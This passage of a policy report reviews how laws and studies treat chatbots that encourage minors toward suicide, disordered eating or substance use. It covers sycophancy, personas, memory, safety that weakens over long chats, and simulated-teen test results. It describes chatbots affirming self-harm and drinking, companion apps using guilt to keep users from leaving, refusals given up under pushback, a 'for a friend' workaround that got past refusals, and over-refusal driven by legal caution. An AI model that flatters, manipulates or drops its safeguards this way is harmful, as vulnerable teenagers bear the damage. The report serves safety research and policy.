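Ofcom makes similar distinctions for social media and search services. Its examples of harmful content include posts that describe suicide as inevitable or as a positive response to problems. Neither body forbids the subject itself, and Ofcom accepts statistics, warning signs, healthy ways of coping, and personal accounts that leave out methods.

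Fiction is harder to classify. Ofcom does not automatically exempt stories, and its examples of harmful content include fan fiction that presents self-harm as a sophisticated or artistic response to problems.

A 15-year-old might ask a companion chatbot to help him write a story in which the main character kills himself. The chatbot might refuse, say it can't discuss suicide, and give him a crisis number. He'll probably write the story somewhere else if a story is all he wanted, but if the character is a version of himself, the refusal takes away an indirect way of telling someone how he feels.

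A harmful reply would portray the character's death as a beautiful release and describe the method, or stay in character and invite the user to die too. In a good reply, the chatbot would agree to write about the character's despair and the people who notice it, without describing the method or suggesting that the death solved anything. It would then drop the persona and ask the user plainly whether any of the story is about him. If he says yes, the chatbot should stop the story and follow its crisis protocol.

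### Dieting and disordered eating

Clinical definitions are of limited help here. A doctor diagnosing anorexia looks for restricted eating that leads to a significantly low weight, an intense fear of gaining weight, and a distorted view of one's own body. A chatbot can't weigh a user, and a teenager may not mention the other signs.

Ofcom instead lists behaviours associated with eating disorders, including fasting, restricting calories, exercising excessively, purging, and hiding these habits from family and friends. But almost every weight-loss diet restricts calories, so operators can't use the list alone to tell dieting from disordered eating. The useful clues are how severe the restriction is, whether the teenager is hiding it, whether they punish themselves for eating, and whether they keep restricting after it makes them ill. Gluck raises the same difficulty about Washington's law,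 which leaves operators to distinguish harmful language from ordinary health talk.

What counts as encouragement also depends on the user's age. The American Academy of Pediatrics has advised doctors to discourage dieting among adolescents, because dieting is linked to later eating disorders. An operator therefore has a medical reason to refuse a 15-year-old a diet plan that it would give a healthy 30-year-old. Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, failed because its answers did not take into account who the user was.

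Suppose a 15-year-old wrestler asks for a very restrictive diet so he can compete in a lower weight class. He mentions no distress about his body and thinks of this as a sports question.

If the chatbot says only that it can't talk about weight and gives him an eating disorder helpline, he will probably decide that it misunderstood him and look for a plan elsewhere. The harmful reply gives him a plan with a daily limit and praises his discipline. A persona written as a tough coach could plausibly reply this way.

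In a good reply, the chatbot turns down the diet and explains, in terms he cares about, that athletes who eat too little while still growing lose strength and get injured more often. It offers to talk about eating enough to train well, without giving him numbers to get below. It asks whose idea the lower weight class was, and whether he has been skipping meals or feeling anxious about food. It also suggests that he talk to a parent and a sports doctor before he tries to change his weight, especially if the pressure comes from his coach.

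Under Connecticut's wording, an operator's defence that the harmful reply only answered a request looks weak, because a plan offered with praise gives the user both instructions and approval.

### Alcohol and drugs

Professionals generally advise telling teenagers first that not using drugs is safest, then answering their questions honestly rather than lecturing. They disagree about harm reduction, which means telling people who may use drugs anyway how to lower their risk of death or serious injury.

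The case for harm reduction is strongest in an emergency. A teenager whose friend has passed out needs to know that this is dangerous and that they should call for help at once. Evaluations of the original D.A.R.E. programme, in which police officers taught American pupils to refuse drugs, found little or no lasting effect on drug use. This weakens the case for only telling teenagers to say no, though it doesn't prove that harm reduction works better.

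Critics answer that a teenager may take safety advice as permission. Nelson's case, if his parents' account is right, shows that a chatbot's advice on "safer" ways to take drugs can gradually become coaching as the user asks more questions.

A workable rule is to give information that helps someone stop, wait or get help, and to withhold information that helps them go ahead, such as amounts, timings and combinations. This probably withholds too much from an adult who will use a drug regardless, but it seems about right for a minor, and it keeps the operator far from encouraging the behavior.

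Suppose a 16-year-old says there will be pills at a party on Saturday and asks whether it's safe to take one after a few drinks. A flat refusal to answer leaves him to ask his friends. It would be harmful for the chatbot to tell him he'll be fine or suggest an amount. A good answer is a clear no, with an explanation that alcohol and some pills can together stop a person breathing, and that a pill from a party may contain something much stronger than the seller claims. The chatbot could then help him plan how to turn the pill down and choose an adult to call for a ride. It should also tell him to call 911 and stay with anyone who can't be woken.

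The Connecticut General Assembly did not prohibit that answer. It discusses illegal drug use throughout, but it encourages him not to take the pill.

### The risk of refusing too much

Operators may refuse such questions anyway. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes most content rules for chatbots, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that vague definitions of harm will lead companies to overcorrect to avoid lawsuits, cutting minors off from useful material on suicide, eating disorders and mental health. This is a prediction, and ITIF does not measure the effect. It mainly objects to a general duty to protect children from harm, like the one in the proposed federal Kids Online Safety Act. Connecticut's list is narrower than that duty.

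*Controlling Companion Chatbots*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, states that Washington's act prohibits chatbots from "discussing" suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The act's wording is "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". A company that followed the firm's summary would block conversations that safe-messaging guidance allows.

Operators also have an incentive to make their chatbots refuse, because a harmful reply leaves a written record that an attorney general can quote, while a teenager who gets no answer usually closes the app. Refusing can do serious harm if the teenager has told nobody else.

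Section 6 of Connecticut's act also restricts offering "mental health services" to minors, which the Connecticut General Assembly defined to include counselling, crisis intervention and peer support. The definition refers to treating a patient's psychiatric disability, so a few kind and sensible sentences to an unhappy teenager should fall outside it. A cautious lawyer might still advise the operator to have the chatbot give only the hotline number.

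California's legislators tried to prevent this with an exception in SB 1119. The bill's list of prohibited replies does not stop a chatbot from giving a child "age-appropriate information or resources concerning abuse, neglect, bullying, or other unsafe circumstances". If a girl asks what to do about a stepfather who hits her, the operator therefore need not worry that the chatbot's answer breaks the law. A party with unknown pills is plausibly an unsafe circumstance too. The wrestler's diet is less clearly covered, because abuse, neglect and bullying are all things that other people do to a child, and a court may limit "other unsafe circumstances" to harms of that kind. Connecticut has no equivalent exception, so operators there have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "encouraging", which should not include giving honest information, although the law does not state this explicitly.

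Examples would probably help more than a broad exception. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filtering too broad. The company published six ready-made classifier policies, including one on harmful body ideals and one on age-restricted goods, but none specifically on suicide or self-harm.

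Ofcom lists examples of both harmful and acceptable posts about suicide and self-harm, and tells services it does not expect them to keep children from genuine support. Georgia's legislature gave the state's attorney general the power to issue guidance on what counts as reasonable measures. Connecticut's chatbot provisions contain no similar power, so each operator will have to write its own examples and defend them if the attorney general disagrees.

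## Why a chatbot comes to encourage harm

A harmful reply comes from the way the model learned to write, from what the operator's software puts in front of it, or from what the company built the product to do. Researchers have tested some of these causes in controlled experiments, including agreement with the user, memory, scattered warning signs and manipulative goodbyes. The evidence on mirrored moods and personas written by other users comes mostly from transcripts, which record what a chatbot wrote but not why.

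### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. If a teenager writes that she deserves to be hurt, a sycophantic model agrees with her.

The usual explanation is that developers train models on user approval. A developer first trains a model to predict text (pretraining), then trains it on example conversations with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to write more like the ones they preferred. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

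Recent work suggests that this is only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of such comparisons. People favoured the more agreeable answer by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often because the user was right. More worryingly, in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, the gap was 23.4 points when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

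*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after the approval stage, which raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that two sycophantic behaviors appeared at different stages. Models fresh from pretraining already deferred to a claim in the question, especially one from a professor, but they rarely dropped a correct answer just because the user objected. That behavior appeared after later training. Yang and colleagues did see untuned models give way to objections, perhaps because their objections escalated to cited sources, while those used by Yao and colleagues simply expressed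 doubt.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the tests covered facts, opinions and everyday advice, not self-harm. Still, an operator that rents a model probably can't remove the tendency by ignoring its own users' ratings, because much of it was there before any user rated a reply.

Sycophancy is common in large models too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted agreeable models more, rated them as less biased, and became more certain of their own views.

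### Staying in character

The persona description comes at the start of the text that the model continues. If the persona is a fiercely loyal friend and the user announces a dangerous plan, the likely continuation is a reply that supports the plan. Safety training makes a refusal more likely, so the reply depends on whether the persona or the training has the stronger influence.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports an experiment on this conflict. Early in a conversation, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one. They also refused more harmless requests, so the personas seem to have made the models worse at telling the two apart, not simply more permissive. Safety training also weakens role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral. A company that sells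 role-play may see that as a defect and choose a model that refuses less.

A kind persona can also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues that found training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Users have created tens of millions of characters on Character.AI, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). No operator can read that many descriptions by hand, and the users who write them may want drama. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions. One had chosen a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book she didn't know. The character seemed like a gentleman at first, then became insulting and possessive, and threatened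 to kill itself when she tried to leave. The model was plausibly following the character's description, but one transcript can't show what it would have written without that description. Chatbots without a persona can also be harmful. Liao and colleagues placed Grok 4.3, a general assistant, in the same high-harm group as the companion apps.

### Mirroring the user's mood

Companion chatbots often echo a user's despair. Most sad people want sympathy, but a reply that accepts the user's feelings can also accept their reasoning. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a catalogue of failures in mental health chatbots, describes replies that reflect negative emotions without offering another way to see the situation or cope with it.

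*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) analysed 1,674 exchanges between Replika and a language model playing users with depression, eating disorders and other problems. A classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies as curious and 20.7% as caring, and found almost no disapproval. Replika frequently mirrored or normalised what the simulated users disclosed, including self-harm and food restriction.

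The two researchers connect these lapses to the app's narrow emotional range. This is an inference, because they did not test whether a more disapproving Replika would give fewer harmful replies. They also set every account to boyfriend or girlfriend mode, which may have made the replies more affectionate. The underlying cause could be that, in most of the text models learn from, a reply fits the tone of the message before it.

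### Long conversations

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company wrote that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. Anthropic has described similar difficulties, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

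OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail. A likely explanation is that the model predicts each reply from the whole text, including the operator's safety instructions and the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, those instructions and the user's first warning make up less of the text, and the software may drop the oldest messages to save space. Dozens of friendly, approving replies also set a pattern for the next one.

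Peart and colleagues describe an experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted suicidal statements at different points in real therapy transcripts, up to 200 turns in. The later a statement appeared, the less reliably models flagged it.

In their own experiment, Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots respond differently when warning signs appear gradually rather than all at once. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other introduced them one at a time across the conversation. The support workers expected nearly the same response in both versions. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 dropped less, from 97%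 to 87%.

Both versions were equally long, so the drop came from scattering the signs. The experiment measured whether models offered enough help, not whether they encouraged harm. But a chatbot that doesn't connect poor sleep, missed meals and withdrawal from friends has less reason to stop agreeing with the user.

Safeguards don't always weaken as a conversation gets longer. *Persistent Personas?* found that models refused harmful requests more often as the conversation went on, and that models with a persona came to behave more like those without one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long stretch of impersonal text before a question slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The content of a conversation probably matters more than its length, and hours of intimate disclosure and approval are worse than hours of homework.

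A chatbot's decline into encouraging harm can start with a mild failure, such as overconfident reassurance. This made up about half of the failures recorded in the simulated mental health dialogues of *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), while approval of self-harm was much rarer.

### Carrying a theme into later sessions

A chatbot's memory can carry a harmful theme into a new conversation. Suppose the software saves a note that skipping meals makes a girl feel in control. Opening a new chat doesn't remove the note, so the model receives it in every later session as a plain fact about her, with nothing to show that an adult would find it worrying.

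In experiments, chatbots agreed with users more when given a profile of them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that memory profiles increased agreement, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

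*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on test items designed to reveal sycophancy caused by memory. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that triggered failures, so the result means that nearly every model can fail this way, not that models usually do.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a risk closer to the cases in the lawsuits, which is that a chatbot may retrieve its own earlier reassurance and use it to play down symptoms that have since worsened. The scenario is illustrative, and nobody has measured how often it happens to teenagers.

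### Keeping the user from leaving

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they generally gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond to a goodbye by having a language model chat briefly with each one and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that there was more to tell. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used one.

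In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after an ordinary farewell, 3.6 after the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, and 0.93 after it pleaded that it existed solely for them. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra chatting. Feelings of guilt explained none of it, so the guilt-laden messages apparently worked in some other way.

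Guilt may matter more in longer relationships. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt obliged to comfort companions that kept questioning their love. But the group was small and recruited largely through online communities, so the interviews can't show how common the feeling is.

It is also unclear how much of this the companies intend. A model playing a devoted partner may produce clingy goodbyes because they are common in romantic fiction. Flourish's record suggests that an operator can prevent them whether or not they are deliberate.

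A clingy goodbye from a chatbot prolongs the conversation and can pull the user away from other people, though it doesn't encourage self-harm. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. The chatbot that threatened suicide over a break-up also presented suicide as a response to rejection, which safe-messaging guidance warns against.

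### Why adolescents are more exposed

Developmental psychologists have found that sensitivity to rewards and social approval rises around puberty, while self-control continues to mature into the early twenties. Adolescents also take more risks when friends are watching, an effect much weaker in adults. An approving chatbot might have the same effect as a watching friend, but apparently no experiment has tested this.

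Another reason is that teenagers become attached to chatbots. In their study of 318 Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues cite theories that teenagers look to admired figures to cope with uncertainty and explore who they are. Many imagine friendships with celebrities. Unlike a celebrity, a chatbot replies, which probably makes the bond easier to form. The teenagers in the posts described losing sleep, doing worse at school, and returning to the app after trying to quit.

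Knowing that the chatbot is a machine offers limited protection. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. Users who knew their companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief. These accounts weaken Character.AI's argument that its disclaimers were enough, though the classifier could not verify anyone's age.

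Teenagers also have less experience to check advice against and often need an adult's help to see a doctor or therapist. It is reasonable to infer from developmental research that these mechanisms affect minors more strongly, but none of the experiments above compared adolescents with adults.

### One invented conversation

Theo is 15 and can't sleep. Most nights he talks to Dex, a persona that another user wrote as a burnt-out musician who drinks, hates rules and never judges his friends. The operator's first chance to protect him was to screen Dex's description before Theo started chatting and keep the persona away from minors.

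In the first week, Theo writes that the house feels empty since his parents separated. Dex replies that nights are the worst and nobody gets it. This mirroring does little harm by itself, but a better reply would have expressed sympathy and asked who else Theo could talk to.

A week later, Theo mentions that he took some of his father's whisky and finally slept. Dex congratulates him on finding what works. Sycophancy and the persona both make that reply more likely. A classifier that looked only for suicidal statements would miss the reply, but one that checked for approval of underage drinking could block it. The software then saves a note that alcohol helps Theo sleep, which it should have discarded or stored as a warning.

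In the third week, two hours into a late conversation, Theo writes that he has been drinking and has taken something to help him sleep, and asks about having another drink. The text the chatbot is responding to already contains the saved note and two hours of approval, and Dex, its persona, tells him to go ahead. A check on the reply that takes the earlier messages into account is the last chance to stop it. The chatbot should drop the persona and tell Theo not to drink any more, to wake his father and to call for emergency help.

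A separate monitor could have intervened earlier. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes one in Ash, a mental health chatbot. Its classifier reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot's persona can't affect its results. When it confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm, the app shows crisis resources and monitors replies more closely for up to five turns. To help Theo, the monitor would also have to cover alcohol and drugs.

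Theo then says he should go and ring his sister, and Dex asks why he's leaving already. A rule requiring Dex to answer every goodbye with a plain goodbye would have let Theo make the call.

### What has improved in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In the company's tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations. When the warning signs were split across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant.

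OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. The company had earlier reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Large gains on a later, harder test suggest that the first figure depended heavily on which conversations the company chose. The new work also doesn't cover disordered eating or substance use.

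Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July 2026, after that announcement, and still got the 3% result. The two findings are compatible because the researchers used the model without ChatGPT's added safeguards, and the warning signs in their tests mostly fell short of a crisis. But a start-up that rents a model for its companion app may get a model closer to the one they tested than to ChatGPT.

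Sycophancy shows less sign of progress. In October, Bhattacharjee and colleagues still found that it increased with personal context. The improvements also hadn't reached the best-known companion apps by mid-year, when Liao and colleagues found that Character.AI and Replika produced far more harmful replies than GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

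## What tests with simulated teenage users found

The test in which Character.AI and Replika did so much worse than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used simulated teenagers. Researchers can't ask suicidal 15-year-olds to try out chatbots, and operators rarely share their logs, so researchers write a description of an invented user, covering age, history, troubles and way of texting. A researcher or a second language model then plays that user in a conversation with the chatbot, and a person or model grades the replies against a set of rules.

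Tests with simulated teenage users have produced failure rates from 0% to more than 90%. Some of this variation comes from differences between products, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a failure.

### General models, with and without instructions for teenagers

The newest and largest test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers general models. In 32,555 conversations, simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 talked to 18 model set-ups, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The researchers reached the models through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, so the results describe the models that start-ups rent, not finished apps such as ChatGPT.

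Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions by branching the conversations. When the chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the software copies the conversation, and the teenager agrees in one copy and refuses in the other. The copies are identical up to that point, so later differences mostly reflect how the chatbot handles the teenager's reaction. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers for up to 20 exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the conversations on 22 criteria.

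The researchers ran the scenarios with and without added instructions. The instructions told the model that the user was 13 to 17, and that it should put safety first, refuse harmful requests and encourage the teenager to seek support from people they trust. They drew on OpenAI's principles for under-18s and cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Every model improved but still failed some scenarios. An operator that knows a user is a minor can easily add similar instructions, so knowing the user's age is useful even before the operator builds more elaborate protections.

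The instructions helped more with some harms than others. The failure rate fell from 56% to 22% for helping with dangerous substance use, and from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence. But it stayed at 52% when a teenager showed warning signs of suicide without mentioning it, and close to 75% for failing to respond properly to self-harm. The instructions were better at stopping behaviour they named than at helping a model detect a teenager's hints.

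The 75% figure is the failure rate on a criterion that requires the chatbot to check for injuries and suicidal intent after a teenager mentions recent self-harm. Even a kind reply fails if it leaves this out. The researchers scored encouraging or assisting self-harm under a separate criterion, so the figure does not show how often models did either. The 75% is therefore more relevant to the crisis protocol in section 5 of Connecticut's act than to the safeguards in section 6.

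Refusals also weakened when the teenager kept asking. Without the added instructions, the failure rate on substance use was 11.9 percentage points higher when the teenager pushed back than when they accepted the refusal. With the instructions, the difference was 4.0 points. In one published transcript, a 14-year-old who has talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asks it to say "I love you". The model declines, then agrees to say the words as a pretence, and eventually types them without qualification.

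The saved reasoning text that nine of the models produced before replying helps show where failures began. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan every step the criterion required, and 14% when it noted the risk and planned every step. When a model deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. Grok 4.7, for instance, recognised that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm and then chose not to ask about it. Several of the lawsuits describe the same pattern.

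The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and their developers have released newer ones since. One group of criteria covers acute harm, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance use and dangers such as abuse. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 10.5% of these criteria with the added instructions and 26.5% without them. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 12.7% and 15.4%, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 30.2% and 52.6%. Without the instructions, Gemini 4 Argon did no better than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, which failed 51.8%, so an operator can't assume that a newer model is safer.

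### Companion apps and suicidal users

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested companion apps, which Mock and colleagues did not. They used the public versions of Replika, Character.AI and four general assistants between May and July 2026, and collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each. On Character.AI, they chose the personas of a best friend, a therapist and a bully.

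Gemma 3, a Google model, played six simulated users, two of them minors: a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. The user had thoughts of suicide in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. The test did not cover disordered eating or measure encouragement of substance use.

GPT-5.4 graded every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as presenting suicide as peaceful or agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless. At least five instances of these behaviours appeared in 85% to 92.5% of conversations with the Character.AI personas, 82.5% with Grok 4.3 and 76.7% with Replika. The figures were 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among the Character.AI personas, the highest rate was for the therapist, which a troubled teenager might be especially inclined to trust.

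With both minors, the companion apps did worst when the danger was greatest. In conversations with the 13-year-old girl, they averaged 9.5 harmful instances when she had thoughts of suicide and 16.0 when she had a plan, while the general assistants averaged 6.2 at both stages. For the 17-year-old boy, the companion apps' average rose from 11.6 to 18.3 and the general assistants' from 3.0 to 5.1. Liao and colleagues caution that explicit talk of a plan may also have made the grader more sensitive.

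The girl opened one conversation by writing that everyone would be better off without her. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself. Gemini later described her wish to disappear as "a desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok gave her crisis numbers but told her in the same reply that she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

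Many of the companion apps' worst replies were affectionate. When an elderly user said she was about to end her life, Replika replied as if wishing her good night. The companion apps gave a referral to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those about a suicide plan, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general assistants. Section 5 of Connecticut's law requires a referral, so an operator whose companion app performed this way there would have trouble showing that its crisis protocol worked.

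Both apps restricted minors by then, so the simulated minors presumably used accounts that the companies believed belonged to adults. If so, the results show what a teenager finds after getting past the age check, but not what either app does for a user it treats as a minor.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but that review did not cover the labels GPT-5.4 gave to actual replies. GPT-5.4 was also grading another OpenAI model, although an Anthropic model got the best score. The gap between 10% and 90% is probably too wide for grading errors to explain, but they could easily account for a gap like the one between Claude and GPT-5.5.

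### Disordered eating and drinking on Replika

The best figures on disordered eating and substance use in a companion app come from Juneja and Lomidze. They collected 1,674 Replika replies and used GPT-5 to grade them, and it labelled 15.2% harmful. The rate was 26.6% for simulated users with eating disorders, 14.5% for those with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 11.6% for those with depression.

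Replika's rate of harmful replies was much higher in scenarios about a particular dangerous habit. When users with an eating disorder planned extreme exercise to make up for eating, which clinicians call compensatory behaviour, 62.5% of its replies were harmful. The rate was 56.2% when they vowed to skip meals and 43.8% when they asked for help hiding their eating from family. Replika told one user that wanting to eat nothing the next day showed "self-awareness and determination". When users with PTSD drank every night to cope with flashbacks, 56.2% of replies were harmful, and Replika promised one of these users that it would let nobody interfere.

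These simulated users do not appear to have been minors. The two with published full descriptions are 26 and 27, and all the simulated users had paid accounts on an adults-only app. A teenager who lied about their age might well get similar replies, but the researchers did not test that.

The scenario rates also rest on little data. The totals imply about 32 replies for each eating disorder or PTSD scenario, from two simulated users, so 62.5% means 20 harmful replies out of 32. Those replies are not independent, because a chatbot that has endorsed a plan once is likely to keep endorsing it. The overall figure of 15.2% has different problems, because it includes nearly 380 replies from introductory small talk, and more than a quarter of the harmful replies came from one scenario in which the user brought a knife into sexual role-play.

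Replika looks far safer on suicide in Juneja and Lomidze's study than in the one by Liao and colleagues. Juneja and Lomidze found that 6.2% of its replies were harmful when a user expressed hopelessness, and none were when a user admitted thinking that others would be better off without them. But they did not test a user with a detailed suicide plan. Liao and colleagues did, and Replika performed worst there, averaging 18 harmful instances per conversation, compared with 6 when the user had only thoughts of suicide. Juneja and Lomidze also judged each reply simply as harmful or harmless, while Liao and colleagues checked for nine faults, so a reply that fails to take a user's despair seriously might count as harmless in the first study but as a fault in the second.

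Juneja and Lomidze repeated their test on Character.AI with ordinary boyfriend and girlfriend personas, avoiding the openly toxic ones. Across 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate.

Tests with simulated minors provide less evidence about disordered eating. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues posed as adolescents and asked chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. They found some answers supportive and others potentially problematic, and concluded that chatbots need to more reliably direct vulnerable users to help. The study was qualitative and not meant to produce a failure rate.

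### The earlier picture from 2025

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two tests of ChatGPT. In the first, researchers opened accounts as three 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight, and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They chatted for up to two hours on each account. ChatGPT gave harmful advice to all three, and to two of them within two minutes of registration. When it refused a request, the researchers could often get it to answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

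In the second test, the researchers sent the same 60 prompts to GPT-4o through the developer interface, 20 times each, and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand. They judged 53% of the replies harmful, including 44% of those on suicide and self-harm, 66% of those on eating disorders and 50% of those on substance use. This test used no teenage accounts, so the model had no information about the user's age except what a prompt mentioned. Later writers have confused the two tests. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), for example, presents the 44% as the rate at which ChatGPT gave harmful replies to the fictional 13-year-old.

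ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity before giving a detailed plan for it, according to Associated Press reporters who reviewed more than three hours of the chats (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

The Center later compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. The difference could easily be chance, but the results show no improvement. In one case, according to Futurism, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, but GPT-5 wrote one.

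OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update from about the same time, on 3 October 2025, that by the company's own measure cut inadequate replies to distressed users by 65% to 80%. The Center's figures are therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT does now.

Other groups tested a wider range of products that year:

- Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers who proposed bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. One girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", a hint at suicide that a filter looking for the word would miss. The 2026 review counts this among the studies that found significant problems.
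- *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), published in the journal JAMA Network Open, examined how the most visited companion chatbots and general assistants responded to adolescent health crises. It left out products with pornographic content and those built for mental health, so it describes the mainstream market.
- Common Sense Media's risk assessments imitated the indirect way in which teenagers talk about suicide. Most chatbots offered crisis resources, according to the 2026 review, and newer models handled explicit statements much better than older ones. Mock and colleagues add that chatbots in these assessments still failed when the warning signs were spread across several messages.
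- ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, used Character.AI accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. Mock and colleagues report that one chatbot offered a 15-year-old a marijuana edible, and that others urged children to hide relationships or medical decisions from their parents.

The ParentsTogether accounts listed children's ages, so Character.AI could not respond to the results by saying it thought the users were adults.

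### The results side by side

The table gives the results that come closest to being comparable. A dash marks a harm that a study did not test or reported only in a chart.

| Test and system | Simulated users | What the percentage counts | Suicide and self-harm | Disordered eating | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues: 18 model set-ups, no added instructions | 13 to 17 | Scenarios in which any version failed | 52% (indirect suicide risk), about 75% (response to self-harm) | – | 56% |
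| The same models, given the user's age and safety instructions | 13 to 17 | As above | 52%, about 75% | – | 22% |
| Liao and colleagues: Character.AI and Replika | Two minors, four adults | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | 76.7% to 92.5% | – | – |
| The same test: four general assistants | Two minors, four adults | As above | 10% to 82.5% | – | – |
| Juneja and Lomidze: Replika | Apparently all adults | Replies | 0% to 6.2% | 43.8% to 62.5% | 56.2% |
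| Center for Countering Digital Hate: GPT-4o | No account or set age | Replies to direct requests | 44% | 66% | 50% |

Disordered eating produced the highest rate in both studies that give figures for all three harms. This may be because a dangerous diet is hard to tell from an ordinary one, and because developers have probably worked hardest on suicide.

### Why the rates differ

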